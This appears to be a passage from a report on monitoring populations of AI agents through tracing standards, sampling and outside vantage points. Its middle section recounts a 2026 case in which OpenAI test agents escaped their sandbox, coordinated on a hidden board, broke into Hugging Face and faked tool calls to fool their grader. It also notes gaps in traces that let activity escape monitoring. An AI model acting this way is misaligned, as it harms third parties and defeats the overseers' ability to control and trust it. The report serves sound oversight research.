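| Benevolence | 5.4 | 0.993 | 142 days |

The four conditions rank in the same order by autocorrelation as by the gap, as the theory predicts. The two measures are not independent evidence, though, because both come from the same set of simulations.

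The runs were set to last 50 or 100 simulated days, so even the longest covered only about one and a half relaxation times of the unmodified community. The study therefore pooled pairs of consecutive days from the runs that did not collapse, and resampled 5,320 pairs for each condition. It does not report how many runs this test used, though its tests of individual values used three per condition. Even if all 5,320 pairs were distinct, each autocorrelation near 0.99 would have a standard error of about 0.002 under the linear model. The difference between 0.985 and 0.989 could then easily be due to chance, but the other two differences from the unmodified community are probably real.

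This test compares communities with different instructions and doesn't follow one community towards collapse, so it can't show how early a warning would come or how often it would be false. It does suggest an operator could use parallel runs to compare a new version with the old one before release. Each run in *Human Values Matter* took about 3,660 model requests, so 200 runs of that size would take about 730,000. The operator would also need realistic stand-ins for other firms' agents, whose current versions it may not know.

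## Tracing standards for language-model agents

Estimating the branching ratio and comparing model versions both require records of which action caused which and who took each action. Large web companies have kept causal records for years through distributed tracing, which follows a request through every program that handles it.

*Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes a tracing system that Google had already run for over two years. One web search could involve thousands of machines and services from many teams, so an engineer who noticed a slow search often couldn't tell which service was at fault.

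A trace is the linked record of one request, and each span in it is the record of one step, with its start and end times. Every span carries three identifiers:

- **Trace identifier:** the same for all spans in the trace.
- **Span identifier:** unique to this step.
- **Parent identifier:** the span identifier of the step that caused this one. The first span, the root, has no parent.

When one program calls another, it sends the trace identifier and its own span identifier. The second program copies the trace identifier into its new span and records the caller's span identifier as the parent. Engineers call this context propagation. Google built it into a few libraries that nearly all its programs already used, so most developers did not have to add it themselves. Without these identifiers, an analyst has to infer causes from the timing of events, as with the Hawkes process, and Sigelman and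 colleagues note that this requires more data.

### One request through two agents and a tool

Suppose a user asks the manufacturer's purchasing agent to buy 500 bearings. The purchasing agent asks a supplier's pricing agent for a quote, and the pricing agent looks up the stock in a database. The request could produce these eight spans:

| Span | Parent | Step | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | Purchasing agent handles the request | 0.0–9.0 |
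| 2 | 1 | Model call that selects a supplier | 0.1–2.0 |
| 3 | 1 | Tool call that requests the quote | 2.0–7.0 |
| 4 | 3 | Pricing agent handles the quote | 2.1–6.9 |
| 5 | 4 | Model call that asks for the stock level | 2.2–4.0 |
| 6 | 4 | Tool call to the stock database | 4.0–4.3 |
| 7 | 4 | Model call that sets the price | 4.3–6.8 |
| 8 | 1 | Model call that writes the answer | 7.0–8.9 |

Sentry's *AI agent observability* shows a similar tree, in which a research agent hands its work to a writing agent through a tool call.

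With parent identifiers, an analyst can calculate the branching ratio by counting runs instead of fitting a model. The trace above contains two agent runs, spans 1 and 4, and the first triggered the second, so the ratio is one triggered run divided by two runs, or 0.5. Counting this way also keeps agents that all start work at nine o'clock from inflating the result.

Measuring the ratio while a cascade is still growing can make it look too low, because the latest events have not had time to trigger others. In the earlier example, with a ratio of 1.2, 100 events trigger 120 and those trigger 144. Dividing the 264 triggered events by all 364 gives 0.73, which looks safe. Dividing by only the 220 events in the first two rounds gives the correct 1.2.

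### OpenTelemetry's vocabulary for agents

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that provides common formats and software for telemetry. Its semantic conventions define the names and meanings of fields so that records from different programs can be compared. The conventions for generative AI cover spans, metrics and content.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans for creating an agent (`create_agent`) and running it (`invoke_agent`). Tool calls have their own span (`execute_tool`), and a later version adds one for running a workflow. The metrics record how long each model call takes and how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) it uses.

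Prompts, outputs and tool arguments are optional in traces. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* explains that coding assistants such as VS Code Copilot omit them by default because they can contain sensitive data. Without them, analysts can still compute call rates but not the similarity of messages.

### Moved to a new repository, but not yet stable

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* gives the status of these conventions as "Development". Business Tech Navigator reports that OpenTelemetry has released a stable version in a new repository, but OpenTelemetry's *Moved* announces only the change of repository. A copy of OpenTelemetry's front page for the new repository lists no releases and has "TODO" in place of the schema's address.

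Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the conventions moved to a new repository in June 2026. That repository still had no official release on 21 August, so the conventions were not yet stable.

Changes to field names can damage a long record. According to Greptime (2026), version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`. Under OpenTelemetry's rules, existing software should keep sending the old names unless the user opts in to the new ones, so two operators can follow the rules and send different fields. Groves (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, warns that mismatched names produce zeros on a dashboard and no error message. An analyst counting calls per provider could therefore mistake an operator's software update for a sudden collapse in calls.

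### Testing the fields against what indicators need

| Requirement | What the conventions offer | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Common timestamps | Start and end of each span | A guarantee that the clocks agree |
| Stable agent identity | Identifier and name of the agent | Both fields may be empty |
| Version | Agent version, model requested, model that answered | A rule that every change gets a new version |
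| Links between traces | Identifier of the conversation | Links beyond one conversation |
| Influence through files and web pages | Identifier of a data source | Who wrote what the agent read |

The agent's identifier is required only "if applicable", and its name and version only when available. The field for the agent's instructions is optional, and an operator could rewrite the instructions without changing the version number. The fields for creating an agent don't include one for the company that operates it, though operators can add their own fields.

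Traces can partly correct for clocks that disagree. Dapper's analysis tools rely on the order of events in a call: the caller sends a request before the called program receives it, and the called program sends its reply before the caller receives it. In the bearing example, span 4 lasts 4.8 seconds and must fit inside span 3, which lasts 5.0 seconds. This limits the clock difference between the two companies to a range 0.2 seconds wide. That is precise enough to order actions that take seconds, but not to measure correlations over 100-millisecond intervals, because a clock difference of 50 milliseconds can halve them. The method works only for machines that call each other.

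Tracing has a larger gap when agents influence each other through shared files and web pages. If one supplier's agent publishes a higher price and a competitor's agent reads it and raises its own, the two actions belong to separate traces, and neither is recorded as the parent of the other. The feedback that destabilizes the bearing market is mostly indirect in this way, so a ratio calculated from parent identifiers could stay at 0.5 while the true ratio passed 1.

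OpenTelemetry offers a partial remedy by letting a span link to spans in other traces. Whenever an agent changed a file or page, the storage system would save the responsible span's identifiers with it, and the next agent to read it would add a link to that span. Websites would have to cooperate. An agent that read ten prices would also add ten links, with no indication of which price influenced it.

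### Do trace identifiers cross company boundaries?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools and data. An accepted MCP proposal reserves three keys for trace context in `_meta`, a part of each message for additional information. The most important key, `traceparent`, contains a version number, the trace identifier, the parent span's identifier and flags. *Support W3C Trace Context Propagation via _meta per SEP-414* dates the rule to the MCP specification of 28 July 2026.

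The proposal specifies the format for sending this context but does not require programs to send it, although DZone describes sending it as compulsory. Software support varies. Model Context Protocol's *Server Context* explains that the Ruby library passes the keys on untouched and leaves tracing to the developer. A change by Kludex (2026) adds tracing to the Python library, but it records spans only if the user sets up tracing.

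Without further work, the caller and the tool therefore produce two separate traces. Langfuse, which makes tracing software, suggests that this can be useful when different teams run the two sides. But it removes the link between the caller's activity and the tool's, which is the most important link for tracking cascades.

A2A (Agent2Agent) is a protocol for agents that call other agents, possibly at other companies. It usually runs over HTTP, so its calls can carry the identifiers in a `traceparent` header, but the calling company might not send them or the receiving company might not keep them. A proposal for the Agent Client Protocol, which connects coding agents to editors, would reserve the same keys as MCP.

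Even if the context arrives, the manufacturer stores only spans 1, 2, 3 and 8, and the supplier stores only spans 4 to 7. Joining them by the trace identifier requires both companies to share their records, which raises confidentiality questions. The supplier might also discard the incoming identifier and start a new trace. The pricing agent's run would then look like an unprompted event, and the measured branching ratio in the example would fall from 0.5 to 0.

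### Sampling at the start or after the end

Recording everything can slow a system down. When Google used its tracing system, Dapper, to trace every request in a web search cluster, the average response time rose by 16.3%. Tracing one request in 16 raised it by 2.1%, which was within the measurement error, and tracing one in 1,024 had no measurable effect. The first production version of Dapper kept about one trace in 1,024.

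Dapper makes that choice at random when a request starts, a method called head sampling. Large and small cascades are equally likely to be selected, so the average size in the sample is unbiased as long as the system keeps or drops whole traces. But the sample can easily miss rare cascades. If ten unusually large ones occur in a day, the chance of recording even one is about 1%. Sigelman and colleagues argue that any notable pattern in a busy service will appear thousands of times. This is reasonable for a slow database query, but an agent population might have only one large cascade before it fails.

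Google was also introducing adaptive sampling, which aims for a fixed number of recorded traces per second. If traffic grows tenfold, the sampling probability falls to a tenth of its previous value and the number of recorded traces stays the same. An analyst who used that number as the call rate would miss the entire increase. Dapper therefore stores the sampling probability with each trace, so analysts can divide the recorded rate by it to recover the true rate.

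In tail sampling, a collector waits for a trace to end before deciding whether to keep it. It can keep every trace that is slow, is large or contains an error, but this distorts averages calculated from the kept traces. Suppose 9,900 traces contain 2 spans each and 100 contain 200 each. If the collector keeps all the large traces and 1% of the small ones, the kept traces average just over 101 spans, compared with about 4 across all the traces.

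| | Traces | Mean spans per trace |
|---|---|---|
| All traces | 10,000 | 4.0 |
| Kept traces, counted equally | 199 | 101.5 |
| Kept traces, each small one counted 100 times | 10,000 | 4.0 |

If every span counts as an event, the branching ratio is 1 minus the inverse of the mean trace size. The true value is 0.75, but counting the sampled traces equally gives 0.99. An operator who forgot the correction would think a stable population was close to the critical point.

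The collector must also determine when a trace has ended. If it waits 30 seconds and a cascade runs for ten minutes, it has to evaluate the cascade from its first 30 seconds. A self-sustaining cascade doesn't end until something stops it, and the collector has to hold its spans in memory until then.

### Two operators who each keep 1%

Suppose the manufacturer and the supplier have a million interactions a day, and each company independently keeps a random 1% of its traces. Each company then stores its half of about 10,000 interactions a day. The chance that both companies keep their half of a given interaction is 1 in 10,000, so together they have both halves of only about 100 interactions a day.

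Machines can all keep the same traces without storing any more data. In Dapper's collection system, each machine uses a hash, a fixed formula that spreads its results evenly, to convert the trace identifier into a number between 0 and 1. The machine keeps the span if the number is below a chosen limit. All spans in a trace have the same identifier, so every machine makes the same decision without communicating with the others. Google used this method internally, but two companies could apply the same formula.

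| Share kept by manufacturer | Share kept by supplier | Complete interactions a day, independent choice | Complete interactions a day, shared formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 5% | 500 | 10,000 |
| 5% | 5% | 2,500 | 50,000 |

The companies don't need the same limit. Every trace below the manufacturer's limit of 0.01 is also below the supplier's limit of 0.05, so the supplier keeps the other half of every trace the manufacturer keeps.

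If the sampling probabilities are known, an analyst could still estimate the total number of interactions, with an error of about 10% from 100 matches or about 1% from 10,000. Independent sampling becomes impractical for longer cascades. If a third company joins each interaction and also keeps 1% of its records, independent sampling leaves an average of one complete record a day out of a million, compared with 10,000 under the shared formula.

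Shared sampling fails if a company replaces the trace identifier, and an operator with something to hide could avoid being sampled by choosing identifiers above the limit. It also doesn't help when one agent influences another through a file or web page, because the writer's and reader's traces have different identifiers. Both traces are again kept only 1 time in 10,000, unless the operators base the sampling decision on something the traces share, such as the file's identifier.

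### Overhead and data volume

Agents may not need such aggressive sampling. Dapper took about 0.2 microseconds to create and close a span, a negligible delay next to a model call that takes seconds. A stored span averaged 426 bytes, and Google collected more than a terabyte of sampled traces a day. If each of the billion decisions that Anthropic's internal agents made in August 2026 had produced one span of that size, the month's spans would have taken up 426 gigabytes, or about 14 gigabytes a day.

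Prompts and outputs take up far more space than the rest of a trace. Suppose an agent makes 20 model calls. The first input is 1,000 tokens, and each later one is 1,000 tokens longer because it includes the whole conversation so far. The inputs add up to 210,000 tokens, or about 840 kilobytes at four bytes a token. Without prompts and outputs, the 20 spans take up less than 9 kilobytes. An operator could therefore keep the structure of every trace but the text of only a sample.

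Collecting trace data can also delay a warning. In Dapper, Google's tracing system, half the data reached the central store within 15 seconds, but about a quarter of the time the slowest 2% could take many hours. If an indicator needs a window of only 4 seconds, collection could account for most of the delay. Google's engineers could also get data within seconds by querying individual machines directly, but this did not give them an overview of the whole system.

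### How complete are real agents' traces?

Nobody appears to have measured what share of deployed agent systems produce complete traces. The closest thing is a May 2026 comparison of popular tracing libraries and agent frameworks by Groves, an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, who calls it a personal ranking. Groves rates Pydantic AI, AWS Strands and Microsoft Agent Framework among the best and says the whole field is improving rapidly.

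Some of the faults that Groves found would directly affect a count of cascades:

- **Missing steps.** OpenLIT attaches tool calls to the parent span as extra fields instead of giving them spans of their own, so a count of spans misses them.
- **Duplicate steps.** If a framework and an added tracing library both record the same call, it appears twice.
- **Lost names.** Langfuse and OpenInference convert the standard fields to their own names, and other software may then fail to recognize them.

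Many companies write their own tracing code, and Groves says its quality ranges from perfect to wildly off. A single component that doesn't follow the conventions can break the trace for every component after it.

Coverage differs even among well-known coding assistants. According to OpenTelemetry's May 2026 description, VS Code Copilot exports traces, OpenAI's Codex exports logs and metrics, and Claude Code offers traces only in beta. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic began a public beta in October 2026 that sends traces from its developer platform to customers' own monitoring tools. Adding tracing to a new agent framework still takes substantial engineering time. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes an attempt to have agents do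 much of this work.

Traces alone can't show how much activity goes untraced. Google estimated that nearly all its production programs supported tracing, but could not give an exact share because Dapper, its tracing system, can't detect a program that produces no traces. For agents, the operator of a shared tool could compare the number of calls in its access log, which lists every call, with the number that carry a trace identifier. If 600 of 1,000 calls carry one, at least 40% of the calls to that tool can't be linked to the calling agent's earlier steps.

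## The agent incidents of summer 2026: what was recorded and when it was read

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment, coordinated on an improvised message board and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents left detailed records on OpenAI's servers, but nine days passed before OpenAI connected them with the break-in.

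Most of the public evidence comes from two reports dated 26 August. One is OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment, but OpenAI set the period they could study, supplied the data and could redact anything not yet public.

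### Who held which records

The table combines the two accounts.

| Date | Event | Who held the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents post the first message on a shared board, on a server meant for software packages | OpenAI |
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices the board and forbidden internet access | One team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; responders find the board and advise that the test need not stop | OpenAI's on-call responders |
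| 4–6 July | Agent traffic brings the server down; responders find that agents had taken control of it, and rebuild it | OpenAI's incident responders |
| 8 July | Tests have resumed, and agents set up new boards | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which shuts them out on 13 July | Hugging Face has logs of the break-in; OpenAI has the agents' messages and transcripts |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | The same |
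| 19 July | A security tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems | OpenAI |
| 20 July | The companies compare findings, and OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible | Both companies |
| 26 August | The two reports appear | OpenAI keeps the raw data; the public gets counts, charts and excerpts |

OpenAI and Hugging Face were in contact three days before either connected the break-in at Hugging Face to OpenAI's agents. On 17 July OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment when OpenAI found out. Hugging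 Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. Each company needed the other's records to make sense of its own.

### Four kinds of delay

The table shows separately how long it took for a system to store a record, for someone to read it, for the reader to work out whose agents were responsible, and for the news to reach the people who needed it. Times are counted from the first successful break-in, early on 11 July.

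| Delay | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Almost none for messages on the board | Logs good enough to recover about 17,600 agent actions |
| Reading | 8.3 days, until the alert on 19 July | Less than 3 days |
| Attributing | About 1 day | About 7 days, and only with OpenAI's help |
| Telling others | Hours for Hugging Face, 1 day for the public, 37 days for the full report | 3 days for the public |

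The figure of 17,600 comes from Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026). The last delay could have been even longer. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR acknowledges that a full investigation, including how training led to the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

OpenAI had useful evidence for longer than the 8.3 days. Its responders read messages on an earlier board on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. When the server failed a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board or understand why the messages mattered. So the longest delay was in telling others within the company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the messages as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and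 OpenAI concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

A second incident took longer to come to light. OpenAI agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. At least 44 of those days passed before the discovery and at least 10 after it. The dates don't show whether the delay before discovery came from reading the records or from working out what they meant.

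### What the reconstruction recovered

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The board's users were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched in these tests.

The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, but a copy of the board's part of the server contained about 20 million entries. Of these, 1.2 million began with the prefix that agents used for messages, and most of those were pieces of files that agents had split to fit the length limit. These files averaged 179 pieces each. An analyst who fitted a Hawkes model to the raw entries could therefore mistake one shared file for a cascade of 179 events.

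Finding the right transcripts took three visits. The first two relied on about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected for signs of the break-in, which contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third, OpenAI searched for every agent that had touched the board, which brought the total to about 1,300. To check for gaps, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to its author. They found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for six more. They estimate that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of it. Some of the rest was lost when the agents' virtual computers were reset.

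The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. OpenAI looked up the exact times of 20 actions, but said it lacked the time and computing power to do this for all of them. Wijk and colleagues estimated the others from moments when an agent saw a clock. In tests against known times, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, though the worst was about nine hours off. The estimates are accurate enough for hourly counts, but not for measuring how quickly one agent reacts to another.

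Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read most of them. This used about $400,000 of computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. The reading agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the attack. They made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and the investigators could not rule out that the reading agents had lied.

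At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained tool calls that agents had faked. The cases that the investigators found were small tests, and the faked calls were meant to fool the program that graded the agents, not people. But agents, unlike an ocean, can falsify the data used to monitor them, so an indicator computed from their own logs needs a second source, such as the access log of the tool they called.

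Even with good logs of the attack, investigators could not have determined its purpose. Fortune (2026), in an article on Hugging Face's own account, described the models as looking for test answers in the company's datasets, but Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that most were trying to learn how the grading worked.

### Did anything change before the attack?

OpenAI's report contains no message rates. Wijk and colleagues chart messages per hour but state only a few values in the text. In the main board's first three hours, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages, or about 400 an hour. Over the next three hours, the rate was about 255 an hour. The average through 13 July was a little over 500 an hour, and the rate peaked on 11 July, the day of the first break-in. OpenAI caused part of the increase by launching more agents on 10 and 11 July.

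The share of agents working on the attack changed more sharply, from about 20% before an agent confirmed a way into Hugging Face early on 11 July to more than 90% later. The steepest rise began at about 06:00, after the first break-in but about ten hours before the agents gained much deeper access that afternoon, so a live count might have limited the damage. But this share is known only because a model read every transcript afterwards.

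One discovery drew in hundreds of agents within hours, which looks more like shock-induced tipping than a gradual loss of stability. The data could hardly have revealed a slower recovery anyway, because the main board was less than 54 hours old at the first break-in. Detecting a halved recovery rate takes a baseline window and a current window of about 105 relaxation times each. Both would fit into 54 hours only if disturbances on the board faded in about 15 minutes or less.

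Someone watching message counts could also have wrongly concluded that the incident was over. Traffic fell at about 01:30 on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended them. But the remaining agents were still downloading private source code on 13 July.

Two other quantities did change beforehand. The first was the load on the package server, which rose until the server failed on 4 July, a week before the break-in. Load on a shared tool is one of the easiest things to monitor, but OpenAI has not published the series, so outsiders can't tell how early the rise stood out from normal traffic.

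The second comes from the training of the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI searched one of the model's training runs for unauthorized communication between agents. The overall rate stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply, and a count that ignored severity would have missed the rise. OpenAI found this in hindsight, in one run, without a comparison with runs that led to no incident.

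To settle whether any statistic gave a warning, OpenAI would have to release:

- **A message log without the text.** It would list the time, sender, readers and type of each of the roughly 63,000 messages. Wijk and colleagues have already matched many messages to the agents that wrote and read them, which is the link between agents that ordinary traces lack. An analyst could use it to count how many agents each participant drew in.
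- **The number of agents running at each moment**, with every launch, reset and shutdown. OpenAI redacted some of these figures as intellectual property.
- **Requests to the package server since April.** The rebuild on 6 July cleared the old board from the live server, but OpenAI says that it preserved the old storage.
- **The same data from tests that ended without a break-in.** Without them, nobody can count false alarms.

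### Test conditions and ordinary use

Incidents with longer delays before discovery may still be unknown, so the delays in known cases are probably shorter than average. Two cases are also not enough to estimate how often such incidents happen, because nobody has published how many comparable groups of agents ran without one.

The Hugging Face case arose in unusual conditions. OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do, and had trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Many of the test's 898 tasks were also impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of them, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

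One operator also ran all 1,200 agents and kept all their transcripts. If the agents had belonged to 50 companies, no single company could have run the search that recovered them.

### What OpenAI changed in its monitoring

OpenAI is extending a system in which models check other models' reasoning and actions for signs of deception, cheating or attempts to bypass security. The system previously concentrated on agents that write code inside the company, but now also covers the training and testing of OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI aims to include every task in which a model can use tools. At Anthropic, a monitor checks every agent action before it is executed.

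Some of the other changes resemble safeguards from older systems. OpenAI is adding decoys that no agent has a legitimate reason to touch, similar to the unused addresses of a network telescope. It will also run regular automatic probes to test whether its controls still work, a check that might have exposed FirstEnergy's failed alarm software in 2003. Its plan also adds alerts for unusual volumes of network traffic, which come closest to a statistic for the whole population.

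The new rules also set time limits. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI plans to make coordination between agents in separate tests one of the grounds for escalation. Responders had found such coordination on 27 June and let the test continue.

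OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It has not said how many false alarms the same settings would have produced.

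## Who can observe agents across many operators

When agents belong to many firms, as in the bearing market, no firm has the others' transcripts. But other companies record some of what these agents do. These companies include model developers, hosting providers, the networks that carry the agents' web requests and the websites that receive them.

### Model providers and cloud hosts

A model provider receives every request that agents send to its models, whoever operates the agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 randomly sampled tool calls from thousands of customers. Nearly half were for software engineering. Claude classified 73% of the calls as having a person involved and 0.8% as irreversible.

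Anthropic had no reliable way to link a customer's separate requests into sessions, so it examined each request on its own. It also couldn't tell whether the trades Claude ordered took place or were only simulated. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in its own coding agent, Claude Code. Its later study covered about 400,000 such sessions from about 235,000 people, but they all come from one product.

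Call rates can be measured without grouping calls into sessions. A random sample of calls with exact times would also work for Wilting and Priesemann's corrected branching ratio, but Anthropic published shares and averages instead of times. If an operator switched to another developer's model, its agents would disappear from Anthropic's data, and the drop could be mistaken for a fall in activity.

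A cloud host can record when machines start, how busy they are and how much data they exchange, whichever model the agents use. The closest published example, *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026), analyses a large agent service using operational data without prompts or responses. The real traces remain confidential, and the public version contains only fitted parameters and synthetic traces. Synthetic traces reproduce the patterns chosen for fitting, so they can't reveal an instability nobody has modelled.

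Tsoukatos, Jananthan and Kepner (2026), in *Agentic Network Traffic Monitoring*, propose monitoring agents through traffic matrices, which record how much traffic each address sends to every other address. They built a simulator in which agents survey a virtual environment together, but did not test the method on live traffic. In a real data centre, many agents may share one address.

### Content-delivery networks

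A content-delivery network answers requests on behalf of websites, usually from copies stored close to the visitor. Cloudflare, which runs one, handles traffic for millions of sites and reported that AI crawling in response to users' actions grew more than 15-fold in 2025.

Such figures depend heavily on what the network counts. According to IBM's *The web's top user?*, Cloudflare's live tracker attributed 57.6% of requests to bots in June 2026. *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which also uses Cloudflare data, gives 35.5% for the third quarter. The figures probably differ because the higher one counts only requests for web pages, while the lower one also includes images, scripts and other files. If each page a person opened caused 2.5 requests in total and each page a bot opened caused one, bots that made 57.6% of page requests would make about 35% of all requests.

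Most bots are not agents, and companies report different trends in agent traffic. The security company HUMAN found that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew almost 80-fold (7,851%) in a year (Fortune, 2026). The content-delivery network Akamai found that agent traffic had fallen in nearly every industry since the sales week of late November 2025, although AI bot traffic as a whole was rising. The two companies have different customers and measured different periods, so both could be right. Anyone using either series as an indicator would first have to separate changes in the agents from changes in the customer base.

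### What 177,000 tools reveal

Tool registries list the software that agents can use. For *How are AI agents used?*, Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute collected tools built for the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Developers package these tools in programs called MCP servers. Stein searched the code-hosting site GitHub, the Smithery registry and two lists of popular servers. A language model removed entries that were not real servers, which reduced 73,338 candidates to 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

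The model then classified the tools in three ways:

- **Effect.** Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something, for example by sending an e-mail. Human reviewers agreed with 81% of these labels.
- **Generality.** A narrow tool works in one restricted environment, while a general one might control a whole web browser. Reviewers agreed with 72%.
- **Type of work.** The categories come from O\*NET, a US database of occupations, which also rates how much an occupation's decisions affect others. Reviewers agreed with 78% of the assignments to broad categories.

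Stein estimated use from monthly downloads, which were available for 3,854 of the servers. Software and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads.

| Measure | Start | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Action tools, share of downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| General tools, share of downloads | 41% (November 2024) | 50% |
| New servers written with detectable AI help | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |
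| Servers that can make payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |

The number of payment servers grew 34-fold, but published tools of all kinds grew 36-fold over the same period, so the increase doesn't show that developers were turning towards payments in particular.

Registries can show new uses early. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic built one into its chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did. Registry data could help track a slowly changing control parameter, such as how many firms let agents set prices.

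But download counts don't measure how often agents call a tool, since one download may serve thousands of calls and tools that run on a remote server need no download at all. Just 13 servers account for 79% of downloads from NPM, one of the two download sites, so a change in how one popular server is distributed could change the totals. Stein writes that the analysis "misses agent use context" and recommends measuring what agents do on GitHub, in digital markets and in payment flows. In the bearing market, a registry might show that a pricing tool had become popular, but not that the agents using it had begun to react to one another.

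### Payments, public platforms and affected websites

A payment network records who paid whom, how much and when, so it could confirm purchases that a model provider can only guess at. It doesn't record quotes that didn't lead to a purchase, and it may not know whether a person or an agent used the card. Stein suggests tracking agents' share of transactions, their concentration in particular markets or hours, and correlations between them, but the study counts payment tools rather than payments. Anyone can read the transactions on a public blockchain, but the accounts that belong to agents aren't labeled.

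Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, is open to outside researchers. The largest collection, from *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026), contains 3.25 million posts and 17.7 million comments by 183,565 accounts, from the first available post in January to the end of July. Only a quarter of the accounts ever commented. The researchers generally don't know which model or instructions an account uses.

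Platform access also limits what researchers can collect. Ting et al. (2026), in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, planned to retrieve 10,000 posts but collected 3,050, partly because Moltbook limits how fast programs can request data. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that the platform's interface returns only part of a deep comment thread, so the project collected 7,243 heavily discussed posts again to complete their threads.

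Missing replies would make a measured branching ratio too low. In *Interaction Theater* (2026), which combines three public collections, only 5% of comments answer another comment, a mean of 0.05 replies per comment. If the collections had missed half of these replies, the true figure would be about 0.10, still far below 1. But agents can also react to a comment without replying to it, and reply counts leave out those reactions.

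*Form Without Function* also found an abrupt change worth testing indicators on. On 11 and 12 February, new posts jumped to 148,897 a day while comments fell below 10,000. An outsider can't easily tell whether the agents or the platform's settings changed.

GitHub offers much more detail about what agents do. *AgentLogs* (2026) contains 28.5 million tool calls by cloud-based coding agents, an average of 45.6 per session with a usable log. The sessions used models from several developers, though GitHub's Copilot agent accounts for 98.8% of the recorded runs. The model is unknown in a quarter of sessions.

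Affected third parties, such as Hugging Face in July, have complete logs of what reached their own systems. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) measures AI search agents from the website's side to identify which of their behaviors put load on the website's servers. It also notes that a search service may process a page once and reuse the result for many accounts, so the publisher's log contains one request however many users or agents then act on the page. If a supplier's price reached a thousand purchasing agents this way, the supplier might record a single visit.

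The table compares the vantage points. The delays inside companies are estimates of what is technically possible.

| Vantage point | What it records | What it misses | Delay | Public example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model providers | Requests to their own models | Other models; results of many actions | Seconds inside the company, months for studies | Anthropic: 998,481 tool calls |
| Cloud hosts | Machines, load, data volumes | Purpose, and usually content | Seconds inside the company | *Understanding KV Residency*: synthetic traces only |
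| Content-delivery networks | Requests to customers' websites | Traffic that bypasses them; agents that pass as people | Close to real time | Cloudflare: annual and live bot figures |
| Tool registries | Available tools and downloads | Actual calls | About a month | *How are AI agents used?*: 177,436 tools |
| Payment networks | Payer, payee, amount, time | Quotes and failed negotiations | Seconds inside the company | Counts of payment tools, not of payments |
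| Public platforms | Posts, replies, some tool calls | Instructions, and often the model | Minutes, subject to access limits | Di Ciocco and colleagues: 17.7 million comments |
| Affected third parties | Requests to their own systems | Everything elsewhere | Almost none | *Fetch, Read, Reuse*: load on websites |

### One agent, three clients

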